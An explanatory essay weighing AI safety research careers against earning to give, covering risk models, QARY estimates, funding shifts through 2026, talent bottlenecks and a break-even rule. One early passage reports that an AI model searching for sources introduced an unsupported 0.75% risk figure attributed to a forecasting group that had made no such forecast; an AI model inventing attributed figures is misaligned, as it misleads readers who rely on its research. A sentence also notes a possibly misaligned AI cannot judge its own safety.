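The two lowest risk figures come from a forecasting tournament. People with strong forecasting records put the chance of extinction from AI by 2100 at 0.38%, and domain experts put it at 3%. The student reported that lowering the reduction per doubling to 3% cuts the annual figure from $5.1 million to $1 million. The formula gives about $3 million instead, which is another reason to treat the published totals with caution.

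The last row matters most for the sceptics the student hoped to persuade. Over 90% of the value comes from people not yet born. A reader who counts only people alive today gets roughly $170,000 per year of work, or $230,000 after the discount on health donations, which some well-paid donors could match.

In May 2026 a member of Samotsvety pointed out that the group's estimate from 2022 was 25%, and that its supposed forecast of AGI from January 2026 did not exist. The student could not trace the 0.75%, which had entered the post while an AI model was searching for sources. The student left the article as it was, warned that other numbers were probably wrong too, and now endorses it only to show what sceptical assumptions imply. The 0.75% still works for that purpose because it lies between the tournament's two figures. The Samotsvety member thought most of the other inputs were reasonable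 and had independently reached a figure in the same range as the one the calculator gives with a 25% risk.

All of these sums are measured in donations to GiveWell's charities. One reader took the post as a reason to do research instead of donating to AI safety, but withdrew the remark when another reader pointed out the unit. Even as a comparison with health charities, the figure should be treated cautiously. Holden Karnofsky argued in 2011, while at GiveWell, that a calculation made of guesses should only partly change a donor's prior view. Suppose a donor initially thinks an option is about as good as GiveWell's charities, give or take a factor of 10, and a calculation that could easily be wrong by a factor of 100 rates it 100 times better. Combining the two as normal distributions on a logarithmic scale gives a best estimate of about 2.5 times better.

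### Why other models give such different answers

A second version of the forum model with 350 researchers assumes that a field of 100,000 would cut existential risk by 20 percentage points and that returns are logarithmic. The next person then reduces existential risk by 0.0049 percentage points. If saving one life costs $5,000, this is worth about $2 billion in GiveWell donations, even counting only people alive today.

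This model's chance of preventing a catastrophe is about 2,600 times higher than the Penn calculation's. A factor of about 32 arises because a doubling reduces the risk by 1.2 percentage points here and by less than 0.04 in the Penn calculation. Another factor of 25 comes from the person's share of the field, which is 1 in 350 here and 1.7 in 15,000 there. The remaining factor of just over 3 comes from the counterfactual share, which this model leaves out.

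A 2026 estimate on the forum LessWrong measures value in years of life. Its low case assumes that the whole field has a 1% chance of reducing the final risk by 1%, and its middle case assumes a 50% chance of reducing it by 5%.

| | Low case | Middle case |
|---|---|---|
| Years of life at stake | 83 billion | 500 billion |
| Expected risk reduction | 0.01% | 2.5% |
| Researchers × years worked | 10,000 × 20 | 2,500 × 5 |
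| Years of life saved per year of work | About 40 | 1 million |

In the low case, a year of research saves about one 40-year life, which the author says a donor could do for around £2,500. In the middle case, a donor would have to give £62.5 million to match a year of research. The two cases differ by a factor of about 25,000, and a factor of 250 comes from the assumed effect of the field.

Both cases divide the field's effect by its headcount, so they give an average value per researcher. When a commenter asked whether most researchers work on catastrophic risk, the author suggested using 200 people instead of 2,000 if only a tenth do useful work. That makes each useful researcher ten times as valuable, but the expected value of a newcomer with a one-in-ten chance of becoming useful stays the same.

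### Research that makes things worse

Every calculation so far assumes that research can only reduce risk. One commenter on the Penn estimate argued that much past safety research had probably done harm, because it made AI easier to sell and so sped up its development. Another thought that worthless research also does harm because it takes attention away from better work.

Safety research can also lead a company to release a system it would otherwise have held back. Suppose a system has a 10% chance of causing a catastrophe, and its developer will not release anything it believes is riskier than 5%. Research lowers the risk to 4%, so the developer releases the system. The research makes the system safer but raises the risk to the world from nothing to 4%. If the developer would have released the system anyway, the same research lowers the risk from 10% to 4%.

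The value of the research then depends on the chance that the developer would have gone ahead regardless:

| Chance of release without the research | Average change in risk |
|---|---|
| 80% | −4 percentage points |
| 40% | None |
| 20% | +2 percentage points |

The example leaves out the benefits of the system and the possibility that a less careful rival releases one instead. Including them would make the research look better. The example also assumes that the developer knows the true risk. If the research only makes a dangerous system look safe, the result is worse than the table suggests.

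The student suggested modeling this as a 90% chance that doubling research lowers risk by 10% and a 10% chance that it raises risk by the same amount. The expected reduction is then 8%, so the value of a career falls by only a fifth. This assumes that the harm is unlikely and no larger than the benefit. With a 70% chance of benefit and a 30% chance of harm, the expected value becomes negative once the harm is more than 2.3 times as large as the benefit. Counting more future people doesn't make it positive, because it multiplies the harm as well.

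The commenter who raised the issue doubted that adjusting a model was the right response. They thought people shouldn't start a career in AI safety until they can explain how past safety work did harm and how they will avoid repeating it. That advice is more useful than adding another input to the model, because the chance of harm depends on the type of research. Work that makes a product easier to sell is more likely to do harm than abstract work with no commercial use.

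### Counting research without pricing the risk

The value of a career compared with a donation to a health charity depends on the probability of catastrophe, the returns to research and the number of people at stake. These factors largely cancel when the career is compared with a donation to AI safety research, because both reduce the same risk. If $500,000 would pay for as much additional research of the same kind as a career provides, the career is worth $500,000 in AI safety donations, whether the formula puts it at $6.8 million or $2 billion in GiveWell donations.

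The Center for AI Safety, a research and field-building organisation, measures research in quality-adjusted research years (QARYs), a unit suited to this comparison. It weights a year of work by the type of researcher, their ability and the relevance of the topic. One QARY is a year of work by a research scientist of ability 1 on adversarial robustness, which means making AI systems resist inputs designed to fool them. A scientist of half that ability who works on a topic twice as relevant also produces one QARY a year. The value of a training programme is the expected number of QARYs with the programme minus the expected number without it.

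The Center for AI Safety also treats research a year from now as worth 20% less than research today, because early researchers can shape a young field and attract others to it. At that rate, ten years of research are worth about 4.5 years of research today, and an endless career is worth 5. One year of research today is worth about six years of research done eight years from now, roughly when a third-year undergraduate would finish a PhD. Someone who instead thinks better AI systems will make research 20% more valuable each year would value a year of research today the same as 0.23 years of research done then.

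These adjustments can change an estimate severalfold. One forum user assumed that AI Safety Camp, a programme for newcomers, produced a researcher for every $30,000 and that each would contribute ten QARYs, which gives 333 QARYs per $1 million. Another user pointed out that the estimate ignored the discount and that the framework counts a research engineer as a tenth of a scientist. After discounting the ten years and counting only half of the participants, the first user arrived at about 75 QARYs per $1 million. A three-year delay before participants start work would halve that.

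Dividing a career's QARYs by the QARYs a programme produces per dollar gives the cost of replacing that career through the programme. The Center for AI Safety estimates that a student programme called Atlas produced 4.7 QARYs per $1 million and that stipends for undergraduate research produced 340. Replacing a career of 4.5 QARYs would therefore cost about $960,000 through Atlas but only $13,000 through the stipends. The lower figure applies only while further spending on stipends produces QARYs at the same rate, and the stipend estimate is for a programme that cost $50,000. The measure also assigns no value to the work of politicians and lobbyists, so it cannot be used to value a career in advocacy.

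## Choosing between research and earning to give

A researcher is worth more in dollars when funding is plentiful. Someone choosing between research and earning to give therefore needs an estimate of that value for the years in which they will work or donate, but most published estimates come from years when the supply of funding was very different.

### The funding overhang and its collapse

Benjamin Todd argued in 2021 that effective altruism had a funding overhang, meaning more committed money than its people could spend well. To illustrate this, he assumed that donors employ 30% of the movement's members at $100,000 each and can spend 2% of their capital every year without running it down. 80,000 Hours published the illustration with a warning that the numbers were partly made up.

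| | 2015 | 2021 |
|---|---|---|
| Committed money | $10 billion | $50 billion |
| Yearly income at 2% | $200 million | $1 billion |
| Members | 2,500 | 7,500 |
| Yearly cost of employing 30% of them | $75 million | $225 million |
| Income left over | $125 million | $775 million |

Membership tripled while the leftover income grew sixfold. The $775 million covers every cause the movement supports, and Todd thought the overhang was much clearer for work on the long-term future than for global health. Donors could also invest the money or spend it on people outside the movement, such as academics, but Todd worried that they would miss some especially good projects that needed people who shared the movement's outlook.

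He also compared the almost $50 billion of committed money with the value of the members' remaining careers. At $1–10 million per career, the 7,400 members were worth roughly $20 billion. He noted that people's skills are usually worth more than physical capital in the wider economy.

By August 2022, falling share and cryptocurrency prices had halved Todd's total to $25 billion, which reduces the leftover income in the table from $775 million to $275 million. FTX went bankrupt a few months later. If the bankruptcy left $15 billion while membership grew to 10,000 (both invented figures), income and employment costs would each be $300 million, with nothing left over.

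In 2023, people working on alignment began to describe grantmaking in the field as limited by funding. One forum user estimated that AI safety funding had stayed level for two years while the number of researchers grew by about 30% a year. On those figures, funding per researcher fell by about 40%. Some people had left well-paid jobs to start projects while FTX's money was available, and then had to compete with more people for grants. Todd based his 2021 prices on a funding overhang, so they were too high for someone making the same choice in 2023.

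### Money in late 2026

Funding has since grown quickly. Coefficient Giving expected its division for global catastrophic risks to grant over $500 million in 2025. In its 2026 job advertisement *GCR Grantmakers and Senior Generalists*, it put the figure for 2026 at around $1 billion across AI and biosecurity, and told applicants that "our biggest constraint is people, not funding". However, Luke Muehlhauser, in *AI safety is extremely bottlenecked on grantmakers* (2026), expected about $1 billion for AI alone.

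Anthropic's stock market listing in November 2026, at a valuation of $1.5 trillion, may bring much more money to AI safety. Its seven founders have said they will give away 80% of their shares, worth $112 billion at that price (Pollard, 2026, *Anthropic's record IPO raises hopes for a charitable windfall*). The company has 5,300 employees and matches their gifts of shares, but many of them cannot sell or give away most of their holdings until spring 2027. Alexander Berger, Coefficient Giving's chief executive, expected AI wealth to add about $40 billion a year to American philanthropy if both Anthropic and OpenAI listed (Stan, 2026, *AI safety's funding wave is waiting on the AI IPOs*). That projection covers every cause, and nobody has published a reliable estimate of how much of the money will reach AI safety.

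Reid (2026), in *$3.5 Billion in Additional Commitments to GiveWell's Recommendations for 2027–2028*, explained that Coefficient Giving and Good Ventures were speeding up their spending because they expected much more philanthropic money in the coming years. If they are right, a dollar donated to the same causes in 2034 will probably do less good than one donated now.

The new funding depends on the value of AI companies, much as the old funding depended on cryptocurrency. Chen (2026), in *Open questions in AI safety grantmaking*, asked people in the field how likely the leading AI companies were to lose around 80% of their value or revenue within two years. One respondent said that an AI model had put the chance at 10%, but that their own guess would have been higher. Chen suspected that several of the largest AI safety funders were heavily exposed to such a crash. If it happened, donors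 whose income depends little on AI would be unusually useful, although one respondent thought that money might matter much less if AI progress had stalled.

A small donor can also be worth more than the totals suggest. Coefficient Giving, in *AI Safety and Security Need More Funders* (2025), said it could typically direct outside donors to grants 2–5 times as cost-effective as Good Ventures' marginal AI safety grants. It gave four reasons:

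- Good Ventures declines some promising projects, including some conservative policy groups.
- Policy groups gain credibility from funders who fit their politics or region, and many grantees want most of their money to come from elsewhere.
- Independent funders can notice opportunities that a dominant funder misses.
- The field as a whole receives little money for the size of the risk, about a twentieth of what philanthropists spend on climate change.

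The second reason can work like a matching scheme. If a group will take no more than half of its budget from Good Ventures, another donor's $1 may let Good Ventures give another $1. The advantage comes from being a different funder, so it will shrink for any group that will accept money from Anthropic's staff. It may last longer for groups that criticise or lobby against AI companies and need to be visibly independent of them.

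Coefficient Giving offers tailored advice to people who give at least $250,000 a year. Someone giving $80,000 would have to find such grants alone or use a pooled fund, like the AI Safety Tactical Opportunities Fund or one of those run by Longview Philanthropy. Coefficient Giving was also trying to recruit donors when it made the claim, and it published no calculation behind the 2–5 range.

### A shortage of people and a queue of applicants

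*Talent Constraints in AI Safety* estimates that 2,000–2,500 fellows will finish training programmes in 2026, about twice the number of people counted in the whole field in 2025. Many of these fellows will struggle to find a post. In *AI safety research landscape through the lens of fellowships*, Garg described applying for short-term AI safety research posts for several months, mostly without success.

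AI safety has both a shortage of talent and a queue of applicants because junior researchers need supervisors, who are scarce. Suppose, for illustration, that the field has 300 people able to supervise four juniors each, so it can use 1,200 juniors. If 2,000 apply, 800 are left over, and another applicant adds only a chance of a slightly better match. Another supervisor would let the field take on four more juniors. *Talent Constraints in AI Safety* describes research managers as especially hard to find, and points out that a good one need not be an outstanding researcher.

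Openings for generalists, who run operations or build up the field, can attract hundreds of applicants, almost none of whom the employer considers suitable. Employers often want both professional experience and detailed knowledge of AI safety, but tend to find committed juniors without the experience or experienced outsiders without the knowledge. Fellowships could teach the outsiders about AI safety, but they mostly select for research skills.

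Grantmakers may be the scarcest of all, with perhaps 30–60 worldwide. Muehlhauser expected a new AI grantmaker at Coefficient Giving to direct more than $30 million in the first year. He argued that with one fewer grantmaker, that money would usually be granted a year later. The hire is then worth the value that would be lost to the delay. If a year's delay reduces the value of $30 million in grants by 10–20%, the hire is worth $3–6 million.

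Commenters doubted that the shortage was as severe as he described. One calculated that 50 grantmakers for 1,400 workers meant only 28 workers per grantmaker, which seemed a light load. A Coefficient Giving grantmaker replied that the count of workers was probably too low, and that much of the job is finding founders and helping them start new organisations. Coefficient Giving has since launched *Project Tailwind*, a public call for founders. Another commenter thought the case for more grantmakers depended on whether this approach works, and had seen little evidence that it does.

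Others asked why Coefficient Giving did not lower its hiring bar, since over 1,500 people had applied in that round. Muehlhauser answered that managers' time is scarce too, and that a team can absorb only so many early-career hires before it needs more managers. This fits the supervision problem elsewhere in the field. It also means that a sincere appeal for staff is weak evidence of an individual applicant's chances.

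The forum user jackchang110 asked why funders reject about 80% of applicants if money is not the bottleneck. A grant takes a grantmaker's attention, and sometimes a mentor's, as well as money, so a funder with plenty of money may still turn down a project of small positive value. Some rejections are mistakes or delays. Muehlhauser acknowledged that good organisations can stay short of money because they want other funders, or because nobody has had time to assess their latest plans.

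Extra money and extra junior researchers can both add little value when the field lacks people to direct them. A low value for donations therefore does not by itself make research the better choice for a beginner.

### When AI does some of the research

AI that can do research changes the comparison again. METR, which evaluates AI models, reported in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly and are getting harder to measure* (November 2026) that public models succeed about half the time on some tasks that take a skilled person up to 27 hours. The length of task that models can manage is doubling roughly every 3.6 months, or increasing tenfold in a year. In the same month, forecasters at the AI Futures Project wrote in *Q3.5 Timelines Update* that AI able to replace the best human AI researchers would probably arrive in 2027, unless developers deliberately slowed down.

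If AI could do safety research, donors could buy research without hiring a researcher. Suppose $20,000 of computing produces as much useful research as an employee who costs $100,000 a year. An $80,000 donation would then buy four researcher-years of work instead of 0.8, and the work of a person who can do only what the AI does would be worth $20,000 a year. Extra money would become more useful because a shortage of people would no longer limit what it could buy.

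An additional researcher becomes more valuable if AI systems need people to choose the questions and check the answers. Suppose one person can direct AI systems that do the work of five researchers, at a computing cost of $100,000. If a researcher-year is still worth $100,000, together they produce $500,000 of research, or $400,000 after computing costs. There is a particular reason to keep people in this role in safety research, because an AI system that might be misaligned is a poor judge of its own safety.

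*Talent Constraints in AI Safety* reports that AI is already shifting demand towards senior staff. Judgement may become more valuable, but beginners usually develop it by doing the routine work that AI is taking over. The advantage of good judgement may also be brief, because METR found models improving on tasks that are hard to score, and the AI Futures Project gave a 35–65% chance that AI would beat top experts at virtually everything before 2028.

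If such forecasts are right, someone who spends four years training may have little time left to contribute. That counts against long preparation for either path and favours people who can do useful work soon, as well as donors who already have money to give.

### A rule for the choice

The comparison can be written as one inequality. Research is the better choice if

*p* × *V* + (1 − *p*) × *F* > *D*

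Here *p* is the chance of succeeding in research, *V* is the yearly net value of the work if it succeeds, *F* is the yearly value of whatever the person does if it fails, and *D* is the yearly donation they could make by choosing the well-paid job from the start. *V*, *F* and *D* must be in the same kind of dollars. *V* should account for replaceability, and for the researcher's salary if donors would pay it.

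If *V* is greater than *F*, the break-even chance of success is

*p* = (*D* − *F*) ÷ (*V* − *F*)

The 2026 forum question *The contribution of average direct worker in AI risks* is a useful test case for this choice. The poster, jackchang110, was a 19-year-old student deciding between four years of computer science and eight years of computer science and dentistry combined. They asked how an average worker on AI risk would compare with a dentist who donates $80,000 a year.

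The table uses three values of *V*: an illustrative $100,000 and the two ends of Todd's range for supporting roles. The second column assumes that failure leaves nothing of value. The third assumes a fallback job that allows donations of $30,000 a year, an invented figure.

| Yearly net value if research succeeds | Break-even chance, no fallback | Break-even chance, $30,000 fallback |
|---|---|---|
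| $100,000 | 80% | 71% |
| $400,000 | 20% | 14% |
| $4 million | 2% | 1.3% |

The choice depends far more on *V* than on the fallback. If Todd's upper figure still held, almost anyone with a realistic chance should try research. If *V* is $100,000, hardly anyone who could otherwise give $80,000 should try it.

In the table, the dentist's dollars are also worth the same as those in which *V* is measured. If *V* is in Good Ventures' marginal dollars and the dentist finds grants twice as good, the donation counts as $160,000. With no fallback, the break-even chance at a *V* of $400,000 then rises from 20% to 40%. If the grants are five times as good, the donation counts as $400,000 and the break-even chance is 100%.

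One reply to the student gave a competing figure of about $5 million a year, from the Penn calculator. That figure is measured in donations to GiveWell's charities, so it cannot be used in the rule alongside a donation to AI safety.

The student also thought that $80,000 could support an independent researcher whom funders had turned down but who might be more talented than the student. This works if the donor can recognise a good applicant whom professional grantmakers missed. A part-time donor will seldom judge research better than those grantmakers, but may know a particular person's work well or be willing to fund something a large foundation avoids for political reasons.

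The high values of *V* do not apply to someone who knows they will be an average researcher. The net value may be close to zero, in which case the dentist does more good. But the student does not yet know whether they will be average, and assuming so ignores the main uncertainty.

Timing is a bigger problem for dentistry. Suppose a computer science graduate starts work in 2030 and donates $30,000 a year, while the dentist starts in 2034 and donates $80,000. The graduate has given $120,000 by 2034, and the dentist does not catch up until the middle of 2036. Several replies raised this delay, and one argued that dentistry comes out ahead only if AI advances slowly, since very fast progress might reduce dentists' earnings as well as programmers'. Dentistry's best advantage is that its income would probably survive a crash in AI shares, but that seems too little to justify four more years of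 training in a subject the student finds uninteresting.

### Testing fit and asking the employer

The rule treats the choice as permanent, although people can try research and then leave. Suppose someone has a 10% chance of succeeding at work worth $400,000 a year, and could donate $80,000 a year from another job. Over ten years, earning to give throughout produces $800,000. Committing to research with no fallback produces $400,000 on average. A two-year trial that produces nothing, followed by research if it went well and the other job if it did not, gives

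0.1 × 8 × $400,000 + 0.9 × 8 × $80,000 = $896,000

The trial is the better choice even though a 10% chance is half of what a permanent choice would need to break even. This holds only if the well-paid job is still available afterwards, which is a reason to choose training that suits both paths. 80,000 Hours likewise advised people aiming for the most demanding roles to have a backup plan, and thought a couple of years might be enough to find out whether they were suited to such a role.

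Before choosing, a person can test their fit for research on a small scale. Replies to *The contribution of average direct worker in AI risks* suggested taking advanced machine-learning classes, doing small projects and volunteering with organisations in the field. Finding the classes easy is only weak evidence of research ability, but finding them very hard is a useful warning. A small project that an experienced researcher critiques is better evidence because it tests the work itself. A single rejection from a fellowship should change a person's estimate of their ability only slightly, because programmes look for different things and have little time to assess each of their many applicants.

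Personal fit affects both sides of the rule. A person who dislikes research is less likely to succeed at it, and one who dislikes a high-paying job may not stay long enough to make the expected donations. Todd thought earning to give could still be the best option for people with unusually high earnings, personal constraints or no suitable role elsewhere. He also thought people learning a lot in a well-paid job might reasonably stay and switch later.

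Another reply advised asking organisations how much they value a recent hire compared with the next-best candidate. The student objected that a 19-year-old has to decide long before any employer can assess them, which is true of the choice of degree. The question is much more useful once a candidate has an offer, because *p* is then high and the employer knows who else applied. The candidate can ask whether the post would stay empty if they declined, how much worse the runner-up seems, and how large a donation to the field would make up for losing them. If the employer would happily take the runner-up and an $80,000 donation, a candidate who can give that much should probably keep the well-paid job.
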